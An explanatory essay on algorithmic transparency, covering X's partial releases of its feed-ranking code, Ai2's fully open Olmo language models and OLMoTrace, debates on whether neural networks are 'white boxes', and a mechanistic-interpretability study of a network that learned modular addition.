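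The next release was a different system in a new repository. On 10 January 2026, Musk promised to publish all the code for recommending posts and advertisements within seven days, and again every four weeks. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) dates the release to 20 January. The new ranker, Phoenix, is a transformer (the type of neural network behind large language models) adapted from an early version of Grok. X (2026) says in its introduction to the code that it has eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". The company withheld the model, and this time it also withheld the coefficients, "for security reasons" according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026).

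On 15 May, X added a trained demonstration model of about three gigabytes that anyone can download and run. It has two layers according to X's introduction, but four according to the more detailed documentation for Phoenix. According to that documentation, the production model has more layers and wider embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent users and posts), and X trains it continuously, whereas the download is a snapshot. The four-week schedule should have produced four updates by 15 May, but a copy of the repository made after the May release has three commits (recorded changes) in its whole history.

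Musk went further in July, promising that X would open its entire codebase and invite third parties to check that the live system matched it, as TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reported. The release of 13 August was much bigger than earlier ones, but it was incomplete. X published the coefficients, many of the filtering rules and the code it uses to train and run Phoenix. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, as saying people could even run the ranker themselves. Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that X withheld the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks the rules. *What's missing* (2026), a reader's inventory of the release, also lists as missing Phoenix's live weights, the advertising auction and several severity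 cut-offs, which X had replaced with 9.99.

The coefficients released in August are, according to X, the ones used in production, but the downloadable neural network is not the production model. Coleman's statement is true in a limited sense. An outsider can run the small downloadable model, or use the code to train a new one on other data, but either will predict different probabilities from the model on the live site.

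Sources disagree about how much a reply counted in 2023. Engadget and CSMaP say it counted as much as 27 retweets, while Bekavac and Mayer and *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* say 27 likes. A like counted for half a retweet, so the two figures cannot both describe the same file. But Twitter changed the file once after releasing it, as Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* confirms. The figure of 27 retweets comes from the first version. The revised version, which Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* reproduces, halved the reply coefficient to 13.5, which is 27 times the coefficient for a like.

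| Release | Like | Repost | Reply | One reply in likes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2023, first version | 0.5 | 1 | 27 | 54 |
| 2023, revised version | 0.5 | 1 | 13.5 | 27 |
| September 2025 | 0 (placeholder) | 0 (placeholder) | 0 (placeholder) | unknown |
| January 2026 | withheld | withheld | withheld | unknown |
| August 2026 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 10 |

### Reading the code backwards

Bekavac and Mayer audited the 2025 repository, which has about 615,000 lines. Reading all of it was impractical, so they listed the parts that X's announcements described as live or new. They then traced each part back from the code that assembles the finished timeline, through whatever supplied its data, until the trail ended inside the repository or led outside it. They call it a dead-end when running code depends on something missing from the release.

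Before classifying a part, they checked whether the pipeline that serves the feed can reach it. This mattered because X had rebuilt the feed in 2025 but left three old pipelines in the repository. The old files refer to 36 settings that the 2025 code never defines, including one that had let posts by verified authors skip a filter. All 36 are leftovers whose names and default values Twitter had published in July 2023, although each looks like a secret setting.

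The auditors sorted the parts that passed this check into four classes.

| Class | What a reader can find | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I, fully inspectable | The logic and its values | The formula that puts an account's reputation on a scale from 0 to 100 |
| II, parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the values in use | The factor that lowers posts from accounts the viewer does not follow, 0.75 by default |
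| III, interface only | A call to something outside the release, and what it returns | The step that attaches Grok's annotations to a post |
| IV, opaque | A name | The table of "evergreen" posts, which X selects for extra ways of reaching users |

An outsider can carry out a Class I calculation in full. For example, the reputation formula takes a raw value based on who follows the account and computes 130 + 5.21 × ln(raw), rounded and kept between 0 and 100. An account with a raw value of 0.00000001 gets 34, before a penalty for accounts that follow many people and have few followers. A Class III part is withheld from auditors, though the engineers who call it may use it as a sealed component.

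To see how the classes fit together, suppose that someone who pays for X's blue checkmark writes a reply, and X considers showing it to a user who does not follow the author. The code can draw on about 35 sources of posts from strangers, and one of them retrieves the reply. Settings outside the code determine which sources run (Class II). The reply passes the first filters if it is less than 48 hours old, is not a duplicate and is new to the user (Class I). Outside services then supply the author's checkmark status, a score for how well the reply matches the user's interests and, if X has switched them on, Grok's annotations (Class III). The code sends the assembled record to a model called Navi, which returns fifteen probabilities.

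Navi is not in the release, so an auditor can see that it receives the checkmark, but not whether the checkmark raises the reply's score, lowers it or leaves it unchanged.

The published code resumes after Navi. It multiplies each of the fifteen probabilities by a coefficient that X did not publish and adds the results. If X uses the default values, the code then multiplies the sum by 0.75 because the viewer does not follow the author and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply, which leaves about 56% of the score. Four filters may then remove the reply if Grok has labelled it as gore, adult content, spam or violence.

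Bekavac and Mayer found 13 dead-ends. Three are missing settings: the production values of the thirty coefficients, the switches that turn whole features on or off, and the settings and data behind the reputation score. Six are models, services or data that the code uses without revealing their contents: Navi, an early Phoenix model, the service that scores shared interests, whatever produces Grok's annotations, the identifiers of Grok's topic categories, and an index of evergreen videos. The other four appear in the code as little more than names: the definitions of Grok's labels, the table of evergreen posts, the source of the gold, grey and legacy checkmarks, and an entire product behind the video carousel.

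X had replaced this system before the audit came out. Bekavac and Mayer studied the older repository because they had begun before the new one appeared and X's help pages still referred to the old one. The August 2026 release resolves some of their questions about the new system, most obviously by supplying the coefficients. On a literal reading of their definitions, it also moves the ranker from Class III to Class II, since Phoenix's logic is now public and only its values are missing. That classification seems too generous, because a neural network without its weights lacks nearly everything that determines its output, whereas a missing value of 0.75 leaves only one number to guess.

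### From a written rule to a learned one

The paid checkmark shows the change most clearly. By default, the March 2023 code multiplied a paying author's score by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for everyone else. Anyone who read those numbers could tell that paying increased reach, and roughly by how much. The 2025 code drops the multipliers and passes the checkmark to Navi as one input among many, and training determines how Navi uses it. The effect may also vary between viewers, so there might not be a single number to publish.

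The older system already used a neural network, the Heavy Ranker, in 2023, and the published coefficients multiplied its predictions. This contradicts Ruggero Lazzaroni, a doctoral researcher at the University of Graz, who told Engadget that the older system counted actual likes and shares, whereas the new one predicts them. In the new system, X replaced many of the written rules around the network with behavior learned in training.

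Gregor Wiedemann, in an expert opinion in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, argues that earlier versions directly revealed preferences for Musk's posts and measurements favouring Republican ones, and that such biases are now in the trained model. His claim about earlier versions is probably too strong. Readers did find labels such as "author_is_elon" and "author_is_republican" in the 2023 code, according to *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm*, but a label shows only that Twitter tracked the category. The 2026 code no longer contains the special cases of 2023, as *X just open sourced its algorithm* notes. Wiedemann's claim about the new model may be right, but the published code cannot be used to check it, because the code would look the same whether or not the model had learned those preferences from users' behaviour.

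John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Engadget that decisions are moving out of view even for X's own engineers. His complaint is about inscrutability, so releasing Phoenix's live weights would not resolve it. Nobody could tell from reading the weights whether the model favours a particular author, though people could run it on chosen examples and compare the scores.

Grok's labels are also hard to audit. The 2025 code can attach thirteen annotations to a post, including spam, low quality and "slop", but doesn't define them. A language model may also label the same post differently on a second run, so even with Grok's prompts and weights, an auditor might fail to reproduce a decision and would need the label that X had stored at the time. X has kept the prompts private in the new repository too. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability* (2026) found that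 the code for detecting coordinated spam loads its instructions from missing files, with a note that X left them out to make the system harder to game. That is a reasonable motive, since spammers could use the instructions to avoid detection, but outsiders have to take the definition of spam on trust.

### What readers of the code did learn

Thickstun calls the January release a "redacted" version of the algorithm and says nobody can use it for real oversight. Other releases, especially the August one, have been more useful than this criticism suggests.

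Users could already learn something practical from the 2023 coefficients. The Knight Institute noted in its analysis that negative feedback had a high coefficient, so users could expect a better feed if they marked posts as uninteresting. It also welcomed that Twitter did not seem to use predictions of how long someone would linger on a post, because people linger on things they would never choose to see. The August 2026 configuration does count lingering, with a coefficient of 0.004 per predicted second, so 125 predicted seconds add as much as a like predicted with certainty. Anyone who shares the institute's concern can now object to this specific change.

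JOPR's walk-through shows that X lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author. The first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5% and the third 43.75%, and the share never falls below 25%. X also reduces the scores of strangers' posts, and of replies and reposts from accounts the viewer follows, to 75%. If two users follow each other, the coefficient for replying to one another's original posts rises from 5 to 20.

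The filtering code applies 26 more checks when the viewer does not follow the author, so a post can disappear from strangers' feeds while the author's followers still see it. This helps explain why some authors suspect a "shadow ban", meaning that X has quietly limited their reach. X also began a trial of a page called Under the Hood, where selected users can download a summary of the labels X applied to their account and posts over the past month.

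Onyx found exemptions in the spam detector that X had not mentioned in its announcement. The detector ignores replies in any thread whose first author has fewer than 1,000 followers. It also skips accounts with a high internal reputation or a grey badge, which X gives to governments and international organisations. The public can argue about these policy choices because they are written as rules.

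The code can also count in X's favour. In the 2025 version, Grok's annotations include a label for each post's political leaning. According to a comment in the code, X uses the label only for statistics, and Bekavac and Mayer found no filter, multiplier or model input that used it. They could not rule out other uses elsewhere in the company, since the code can log how many left-leaning and right-leaning posts each user saw.

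### Whether accountability requires source code

Joshua Kroll and six co-authors argued in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) that publishing source code is neither sufficient nor necessary for holding an automated system to account. Bekavac and Mayer draw on two of the paper's reasons why it is insufficient. Code alone rarely shows how a decision came about, because the outcome also depends on the inputs and the conditions under which the code ran. Outsiders also cannot confirm that the published code is the code in use.

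Kroll and his co-authors thought it unnecessary because an organisation can prove some things about a decision without revealing the rule behind it. Before making any decisions, the organisation can publish a cryptographic commitment to the rule, the digital equivalent of leaving a sealed envelope with a notary. Later it can prove that a given decision followed from that rule while keeping the rule secret. This shows that the organisation applied one rule to everybody, but not that the rule is a good one.

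X's releases support the claim that code is insufficient. To find out why a particular post reached them yesterday, a user would need X's record of their history, that day's version of the model and the state of every switch. It also remains uncertain whether X runs the published code. ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026) reports that outside researchers had early access in August and were able to train and run Phoenix. This shows that the code works, but not that the live site uses it. Coleman says the site does use it, but the check that Musk promised in July or a commitment of the kind that Kroll proposed would be better evidence.

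Some questions about X's recommendation system can be answered without its code. An experiment with nearly 5,000 users found that turning on the "For You" feed could shift people's political opinions in a conservative direction, and that the shift persisted after they returned to a chronological feed (summarised in Nature Asia, 2026). The experimenters needed only users and a choice between two feeds. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) describes a study that found the feed serves more rage-bait to people who call themselves Democrats, although the exact reason is unclear.

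Code can sometimes supply such a reason. It may not be necessary for finding a harm, but it can be the best evidence of who caused the harm. An outsider who noticed in 2023 that paying accounts reached more people would have struggled to tell whether X was deliberately boosting those accounts or they simply posted more. The two multipliers in the published code showed at once that the boost existed.

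### What the Digital Services Act asks for

X published its code voluntarily. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) sets requirements for recommender systems, with extra duties for platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, but none of its provisions mentions source code.

Under Article 27, a platform must state the main parameters of its recommender system in plain language. Publishing hundreds of thousands of lines of code does not meet this requirement, even if the code is complete. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling the user. Articles 34 and 35 require them to assess and reduce the systemic risks their services create, such as harm to elections or children, and list the design of the recommender system as a factor. When a platform restricts the visibility of a post, including by demoting it,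 Article 17 entitles the person who posted it to a statement of reasons. A user in France can therefore ask why X's spam detector scored their reply at zero, but, as Onyx notes, a user in South Africa has no equivalent right.

Onyx concludes that X did not break the DSA by withholding its spam instructions, because none of these duties extends to prompts or weights. It adds that the duties contain no exemption for information that people might use to game the system, so X cannot refuse a statement of reasons on that ground.

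The European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act in December 2025 for its advertising archive, its handling of researchers' access to data and the deceptive design of its paid checkmark. The decision did not concern how X ranks posts.

Beyond the duties to inform users, Article 40 lets regulators require a platform to explain the design and logic of its recommender system, and lets vetted researchers request non-public data they need to study systemic risks. Bekavac and Mayer think such requests could extend to source code, and they offer their dead-ends as a list of what to ask for. For instance, to find out whether the checkmark still increases a post's reach, they would request the model's scores for matched posts with the checkmark switched on and off. A researcher could answer the question from those scores without access to the code or weights.

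## A language model with everything published

X published its ranking code without the model that does the ranking. By contrast, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research non-profit in Seattle, has published nearly everything it could about its Olmo language models. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Companies build chatbots from such models.

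Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025, in versions with 7 billion and 32 billion weights, and three weeks later added stronger 32-billion-weight versions called Olmo 3.1. In March 2026, it released Olmo Hybrid, a fully open model with 7 billion weights and a partly different architecture (Ai2, 2026). Olmo 3 is the more demanding case because it comes in a larger size.

Ai2's announcement, *Olmo 3*, says that models should be "fully inspectable, not black boxes". The model meets this standard if "black box" means a withheld model. Ai2 uses the term in that sense in *Open by design* (2026), which warns that researchers without access to weights, training data and methods are studying a black box. *Olmo 3* also claims that people can see why the model does what it does. Publication alone can't make this possible, because a published model can still be inscrutable.

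### What Ai2 released

The technical report *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch et al., 2025) describes training in stages. In pretraining, the model trains on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers, code and mathematics. Midtraining adds 100 billion tokens of harder material, and a further stage trains the model to handle long documents. These stages produce a base model, which continues texts but isn't yet a good assistant. Post-training turns it into one, using example answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems.

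Most developers who call a model open publish only its final weights. These open-weight models include Alibaba's Qwen 3, Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3. A fully open model also comes with its training data and code.

| Part | Olmo 3 | Typical open-weight model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final weights | Yes | Yes |
| Checkpoints (weights saved during training) | From every stage | Few or none |
| Training data | The exact mixes, and the larger pools behind them | No |
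| Training code | Yes | Usually not |
| Code for cleaning the data | Yes | Usually not |
| Test suite and training logs | Yes | Rarely in full |

Alibaba didn't even publish the base model for its 32-billion-weight Qwen 3. Openness does not seem to have made Ai2's model much worse at this size. Olmo 3.1 Think scores 78.1 on the 2025 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, against 70.9 for that Qwen model, but it scores lower on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, with 57.5 against 67.3.

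Anyone who downloads Olmo 3 knows which model they are running, whereas users of X cannot know this about Phoenix. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training the original 32-billion-weight Think model took about 56 days on 1,024 processors, which would cost $2.75 million to rent. Because repeating the training is so expensive, Ai2 also offers small samples of the data for cheaper experiments.

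Some of the post-training data is synthetic, meaning that other models wrote it. Anyone can read those examples, but if the model that wrote them was trained on unpublished data, outsiders cannot trace them back past that model.

### What counts as open source

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit, has maintained the standard definition of open-source software since 1998. That definition centres on source code, which is only one part of a learned model, so in October 2024 the OSI published a separate Open Source AI Definition. Under this definition, people must be free to use, study, modify and share the system, and the developer must provide the weights, the complete code for training and running it, and what the OSI calls "data information".

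Data information is a description of all the training data, including any that the developer cannot share. The developer can keep the data itself private, but the description must cover where the data came from, how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it, and where to get whatever is public or for sale. It must be detailed enough that a skilled person could use it to build a substantially equivalent system.

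The OSI wanted the term to be usable in fields such as medicine, where developers often cannot lawfully share their training data. Critics, including the Software Freedom Conservancy, objected that allowing developers to withhold data weakens the meaning of open source, because people cannot fully study or reproduce a model without it. The Free Software Foundation holds that a model is not free unless its training data is free too. It accepts that there can be good moral reasons to keep medical records private, but would still call a model trained on them non-free.

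The OSI's position is easiest to defend for the freedom to modify. People usually adapt a language model by training the published weights a little further on new examples, and they rarely need the original training data. The critics are right about the freedom to study. A description of the training data does not let anyone search it for a passage or find out whether it included the questions on a test. It is also hard to check whether a description meets the OSI's standard, since few people can afford to build an equivalent system from it.

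Olmo 3 goes beyond what the OSI requires. It may still not qualify under the Free Software Foundation's stricter view, because much of the data is web text and Ai2 cannot waive its writers' copyright.

### What outsiders can do with the release

With the weights, a researcher can record every value the network computes. In the 7-billion-weight version of Olmo 2, the previous generation, each token produces 4,096 numbers at each of 32 layers, or about 131,000 in total. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) used such numbers to predict activity in human brains. The researchers compared ten checkpoints, from a billion tokens into training to about four trillion, and linked a difference between the brain's left and right sides to the model's growing command of language. They chose Olmo 2 because they knew of no better model under 10 billion weights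 with enough published checkpoints. They could not have followed this development in a model released with only its final weights.

A researcher can also edit weights, as the bank's examiner did in the first section, or compute gradients. A gradient gives, for each weight, how fast the model's error would change if that weight rose slightly. Training consists largely of repeating one step:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient for that weight

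Consider the bank's loan score again, 2 + 1.5*a* − 4*b* + 0.5*c*, and the applicant with an income of 4,000, one missed payment and six years at his address, who scored 7. Suppose that he failed to repay and the bank decides that he should have scored 5. If it measures error as the square of the difference, the error is (7 − 5)² = 4. The gradient for each weight is 2 × (7 − 5) times the matching input, which gives 16 for income, 4 for missed payments and 24 for years at the address. The gradient for the constant is 4. With a learning rate of 0.005, one step produces:

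score = 1.98 + 1.42*a* − 4.02*b* + 0.38*c*

The applicant now scores 5.92. The bank needed the weights to do this, but nobody had to know what any of them meant. The same procedure works on a network with 32 billion weights.

Access to the training data as well as the weights settles questions that the weights alone leave open. Ettinger and colleagues describe a problem in reinforcement learning research, where most experiments start from open-weight models. If the developer's midtraining data contained the test questions, rewards unrelated to correct answers can improve scores as much as rewards for correct answers. Outsiders can't rule this out without seeing the data. For one family of Olmo 3 models, Ai2 removed overlaps between the reinforcement learning problems and the earlier training data, and anyone can check its work.

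### Tracing an answer back to the training text

Ai2 also provides OLMoTrace, a tool that highlights passages in a model's answer that appear word for word in its training data. For the largest Olmo 2 model, it searches 4.6 trillion tokens of training data in a few seconds (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, *OLMoTrace*, 2025).

The tool relies on an index prepared in advance. Take a training text of six words, "the dog ran to the park". The index lists the text starting from each word in turn, in alphabetical order:

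- dog ran to the park
- park
- ran to the park
- the dog ran to the park
- the park
- to the park

Suppose the model writes "the dog ran home". The tool looks up where this phrase would belong in the list. If the exact phrase is missing, the entry that shares the longest opening with it is either just before or just after that position. The tool repeats the lookup starting from each word of the answer.

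| Answer from each word on | Best neighbour in the list | Shared opening |
| --- | --- | --- |
| the dog ran home | the dog ran to the park | the dog ran |
| dog ran home | dog ran to the park | dog ran |
| ran home | ran to the park | ran |
| home | none | none |

The tool keeps only "the dog ran", since the shorter matches lie inside it. Each comparison in an alphabetical list rules out half of the remaining entries, so finding a place among 4.6 trillion entries takes about 42 comparisons.

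Answers contain many trivial matches, so OLMoTrace multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the smallest products, which tend to be long or contain rare words. It keeps one match for every 20 tokens of the answer, or 23 matches for an answer of average length (458 tokens). It fetches up to ten documents for each match, then ranks all the documents by how closely their wording fits the question and answer as a whole.

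Finding Olmo's words in its training data helps users check facts. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, Olmo writes that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and the user can open web pages in the training data that contain the same words and judge whether they are reliable. But a match can explain little about how Olmo produced its answer. In another example, Olmo solves a competition problem and correctly calculates that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten. The identical line occurs in its post-training data, but the match doesn't show whether Olmo memorised that line or learned to do such calculations from thousands of others.

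OLMoTrace shows users where the words in a model's answer also occur in its training data, and Liu and colleagues warn against reading the documents it finds as causes of the answer. Despite this warning, Ai2's announcement says that OLMoTrace lets people see "not only what the model is doing, but why". The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model* goes further, reporting that users can trace steps in the model's reasoning to the exact data that produced them.

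A missing match is just as hard to interpret, since the model may have learned something from a document and worded it differently. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables, where each new name interrupts a match. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 29.7 to 45.3 points below another method on a 100-point measure of how high the true source ranks in the results. On seven-token passages it scored higher than the other method, because passages that short rarely contain a renamed variable.

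A different technique, the influence function, does address causes by using gradients to estimate how much each training example affected a given answer. Liu and colleagues say it needs too much computation to use on trillions of tokens.

### Whether a neural network is a "white box"

A dispute from late 2023 shows that the word "box" can confuse even people who know the technology well. In their essay *AI is easy to control*, Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose called AI systems white boxes and human brains black boxes. Byrnes (2023) quotes their reasoning in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. If people could observe and modify everything in a brain, they could calculate exactly which changes to its connections would produce a desired change in behaviour. Parents can't do this, so they rely on role models, rewards and punishments, which work fairly well but not reliably.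 Developers can do it with a neural network, using gradient descent (repeated steps like the one on the loan score).

Pope and Belrose use "white box" to describe what a developer can do to a model, so the term would apply equally to a commercial model whose weights nobody outside the company has seen.

Soares (2023), in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, replied that there is a huge gap between having the weights and understanding what goes on inside the model. Nate Soares leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic. He agreed that having the weights is a reason for hope, but thought research into what they mean was moving too slowly. He also expected people to learn from such research how to make AI more capable before they learned how to make it safe.

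Pope replied in the comments that Soares, who admitted to only skimming the essay, had misread it. Pope said his point was that optimisation controls behaviour better with white-box access than without it, even when the person using it has no idea how the system works inside. He said this had almost nothing to do with understanding networks.

Pope is right about what the argument was, although "white box" is an odd name for something nobody needs to understand. The loan example supports him, since one gradient step moved the applicant's score most of the way from 7 to 5 without anyone interpreting a weight. But the same step also changed the score of a second applicant, who has an income of 1,000, no missed payments and four years at her address. Her score fell from 5.5, which was enough for a loan, to 4.92, and the bank now refuses her.

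The bank can see from a formula that years at an address now count for less, but with a large network it would have to discover this side effect by testing, and it might not think to test her case. So Pope's answer shows that developers can push a model towards the behaviour they want on the examples they use, but not that the model will behave well in situations unlike those examples. Understanding the model's computation would help them judge that.

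Soares raised that question too. He compared training with evolution, which shaped humans to reproduce but didn't stop them from inventing birth control. Pope dismissed the comparison because the two processes work so differently. He may be right about evolution, but the second applicant's refusal doesn't depend on the comparison.

Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, proposed that people drop both "black box" and "white box" and say what they mean. He thought everybody could agree on two facts. The first is that if a language model reliably writes "apple" after some prompt, it might take decades of work to explain satisfactorily why it didn't write "banana", whereas if an aeroplane tends to pitch left in thin air, its designers can probably explain why quite soon. The second is that anyone training a language model can view all its weights and activity and run gradient descent on it, which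 nobody can do even with a mouse's brain.

Olmo 3 is inscrutable even though everybody has white-box access to it. "Decades" now seems too pessimistic for some behaviours, as researchers have since decoded small networks in full and explained parts of what large ones do. Soares and Pope would have avoided an argument by dropping the terms, but as Byrnes himself says, that would not have settled how safe AI is.

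Byrnes also argued that the essay would not apply to future AI systems trained in a very different way. Belrose disagreed in a comment on Byrnes's post, saying that the arguments hold widely as long as developers use some form of white-box optimisation rather than, say, carrot-and-stick incentives. The essay's case therefore depends on how well such optimisation works outside the training examples, and neither fact on Byrnes's list is enough to determine that.

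### Two kinds of opacity and where they come from

Soares and Pope were arguing about how a finished network works. In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard (2024) separates that question from how the network got its weights. He calls a network inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input, and training-opaque if they cannot say how its weights resulted from its training data. A doctor can likewise justify a diagnosis in two ways, by pointing to a patch on the X-ray or by recalling earlier patients with the same symptoms.

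Søgaard wants to know which features of neural networks cause each kind of opacity. He starts with a model that everybody considers transparent, such as a small decision tree, and adds one feature at a time. If the model becomes opaque, the added feature is sufficient for opacity. Removing one feature from a network is a poor test, because the others may keep it opaque.

| Feature added | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? | Main reason |
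| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size | Yes | No | Nobody can hold a million branches in mind, but each number may still come from a simple count |
| Continuous values | No | No | A small model that combines probabilities is easy to follow |
| Nonlinearity | No | No | A short tree can be nonlinear and readable |
| Internal values without a fixed meaning | No | No | People cope with shorthand, such as "mass" for volume times density |
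| Training in successive batches | No | Yes, if the order affects the result | Even two weights depend on a sequence of examples that nobody recorded |

Søgaard argues that nonlinearity does not in itself make a model opaque, although many people blame it for the opacity of neural networks. His example is a tree that assigns red cylinders and blue boxes to one class, and red boxes and blue cylinders to the other. The tree is nonlinear because the effect of colour depends on shape, yet it is easy to read. He concedes that a long chain of nonlinear steps would be hard to follow, but attributes this to its length, which is a form of size.

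Testing features one at a time could miss their combined effects. Søgaard replies that people usually regard some models as transparent even though they combine size, internal values without a fixed meaning and training in batches. He also knows of no small model that is inference-opaque. This answers only part of the objection. By his definition, a linear score with a million inputs and an equally large neural network are both inference-opaque because of their size. But people can still read off what each input does in the linear score, as they can in the bank's, so nonlinearity seems to make the network considerably more opaque. The hypothesis about small models is also weaker than it looks, because researchers who decoded small networks had to do much more than inspect them.

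Publishing Olmo 3's weights does not reduce its inference-opacity, but its training-opacity should be easier to reduce. Søgaard says that this requires a complete history of the training, and Ai2 has published much of that history as data, logs and checkpoints. The difficulty is the size of a complete history. Søgaard estimates that a network with *n* weights trained on *m* batches goes through at least *m* × *n*² interactions, which is about 10²¹ per batch for a model with 32 billion weights.

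### Why training stays opaque with full access

In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) ask why even people with complete access do not understand how a network learns. Their term, learning opacity, is broader than Søgaard's. It covers anything puzzling about how the weights change during training, such as why one run settles quickly and another never does. They compare training to complex systems in nature, such as weather or animal populations, and find three shared properties.

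Developers begin training with random weights, and the result depends heavily on the distribution they draw them from. Stein and Raidl cite an experiment in which a network learned its task from one distribution but failed to learn it from another that differed in a single parameter. A simple formula for population size is also sensitive to its starting point. Each generation's size is 4 × *x* × (1 − *x*), where *x* is the size of the previous generation. A population that starts at 0.51 reaches 0.530 after ten generations, while one that starts at 0.52 reaches 0.996. Stein and Raidl acknowledge that the parallel is loose, because in neural networks the choice of distribution matters more than the exact starting values.

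Training also involves feedback. In the loan example, the step for each weight depended on the applicant's current score, which depended on all the weights. The step changed the score to 5.92, so the next step would differ for every weight. A patient person can follow this process with four weights, but nobody has found a manageable theory of the whole process with billions, even though every step is known exactly. Researchers mostly run experiments and generalise from the results, with the usual risks of bad statistics and selective reporting.

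The third property is sensitivity to the data and its order. In one experiment that Stein and Raidl describe, researchers trained a network to recognise shapes, starting with easy ones such as squares and circles. Its final performance depended on when they switched to harder shapes. In another, a change to one training image, too slight for a person to see, reversed the network's answers on 16 of 30 test images.

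Stein and Raidl conclude that learning opacity does not come from limited access, and that some of its sources may be irreducible because removing them would change how networks learn. Their point about access is convincing. They define complete access as having the learning algorithm, its settings, the training data and the source code, and Ai2 has given the public roughly that. Their case for irreducibility is weaker, since meteorologists understand a lot about storms without following every parcel of air, and Stein and Raidl themselves suggest studying training at a coarser scale. They also deny that human cognitive limits cause the problem, yet two of their three arguments are that experts cannot predict what a change to the training will do, which sounds very much like a cognitive limit.

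Publishing everything lets outsiders run experiments on training that they could not run on an open-weight model. Suppose a researcher suspects that Olmo 3 learned a false claim from one document in its midtraining data. She can retrain the model without that document, starting from the last checkpoint before midtraining. At Ai2's prices, midtraining the 32-billion-weight model costs about $74,000, and she would also have to repeat the later stages. If the false claim disappeared, she would need several more runs, some with the document and some without, to be confident that it had not disappeared by chance.

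## A small network decoded in full

Ai2 published nearly everything about Olmo 3, but people still cannot follow its computation. Researchers understand much more about a network that only adds two whole numbers modulo 113. It returns the remainder after dividing their sum by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues say that they "fully reverse engineer" the algorithm it learned. They also published trained weights and a notebook for repeating the analysis. Nothing important is withheld, so the network could be a black box only if people could not follow its computation.

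The network is a one-layer transformer with about 227,000 weights. Nanda's team trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all of these right but failed on the other pairs until around the 10,000th pass through the data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump grokking. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), somebody discovered it by leaving a model training while on vacation. Nanda's team wanted to know what had changed inside the network.

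### How the network adds

On their account, the network places each number on a circle, like the hours on a clock, and turns addition into rotation. It uses several circles, each with its own frequency *k*. On each circle, the number *a* sits at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113, and the network represents it by the coordinates cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*).

The middle of the network has an attention step, which brings the two numbers together, and a layer of 512 simple units called neurons. Between them they combine the coordinates according to two identities from school trigonometry:

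cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

These are the coordinates of the sum. The output weights then give every candidate answer *c* a score:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

A cosine is greatest when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the right answer scores highest.

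An ordinary clock face, with modulus 12 and one frequency, is small enough to work by hand. Each step is 30°. To add 9 and 5, put 9 at 270°, with coordinates (0, −1), and 5 at 150°, with coordinates (−0.87, 0.5). The identities give:

cosine of the sum = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sine of the sum = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

To score a candidate, multiply these by the candidate's own coordinates and add.

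| Candidate | Coordinates | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (0.87, 0.5) | 0.87 |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 1 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | 0.87 |
| 8 | (−0.5, −0.87) | −1 |

The answer is 2, as it should be, since 14 − 12 = 2.

With 113 numbers on the circle, every frequency gives some wrong answer a score of 0.998, close to the right answer's 1. The network therefore adds up the scores from five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. An answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998 on the first circle but does badly on two of the others. If all five counted equally, its total would be about 1.4, against 5 for the right answer.

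### The evidence for this account

The researchers first noticed that nearly everything in the network was periodic. They applied a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, to the weights that encode the input numbers. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had appreciable strength, and the later parts of the network made significant use of five.

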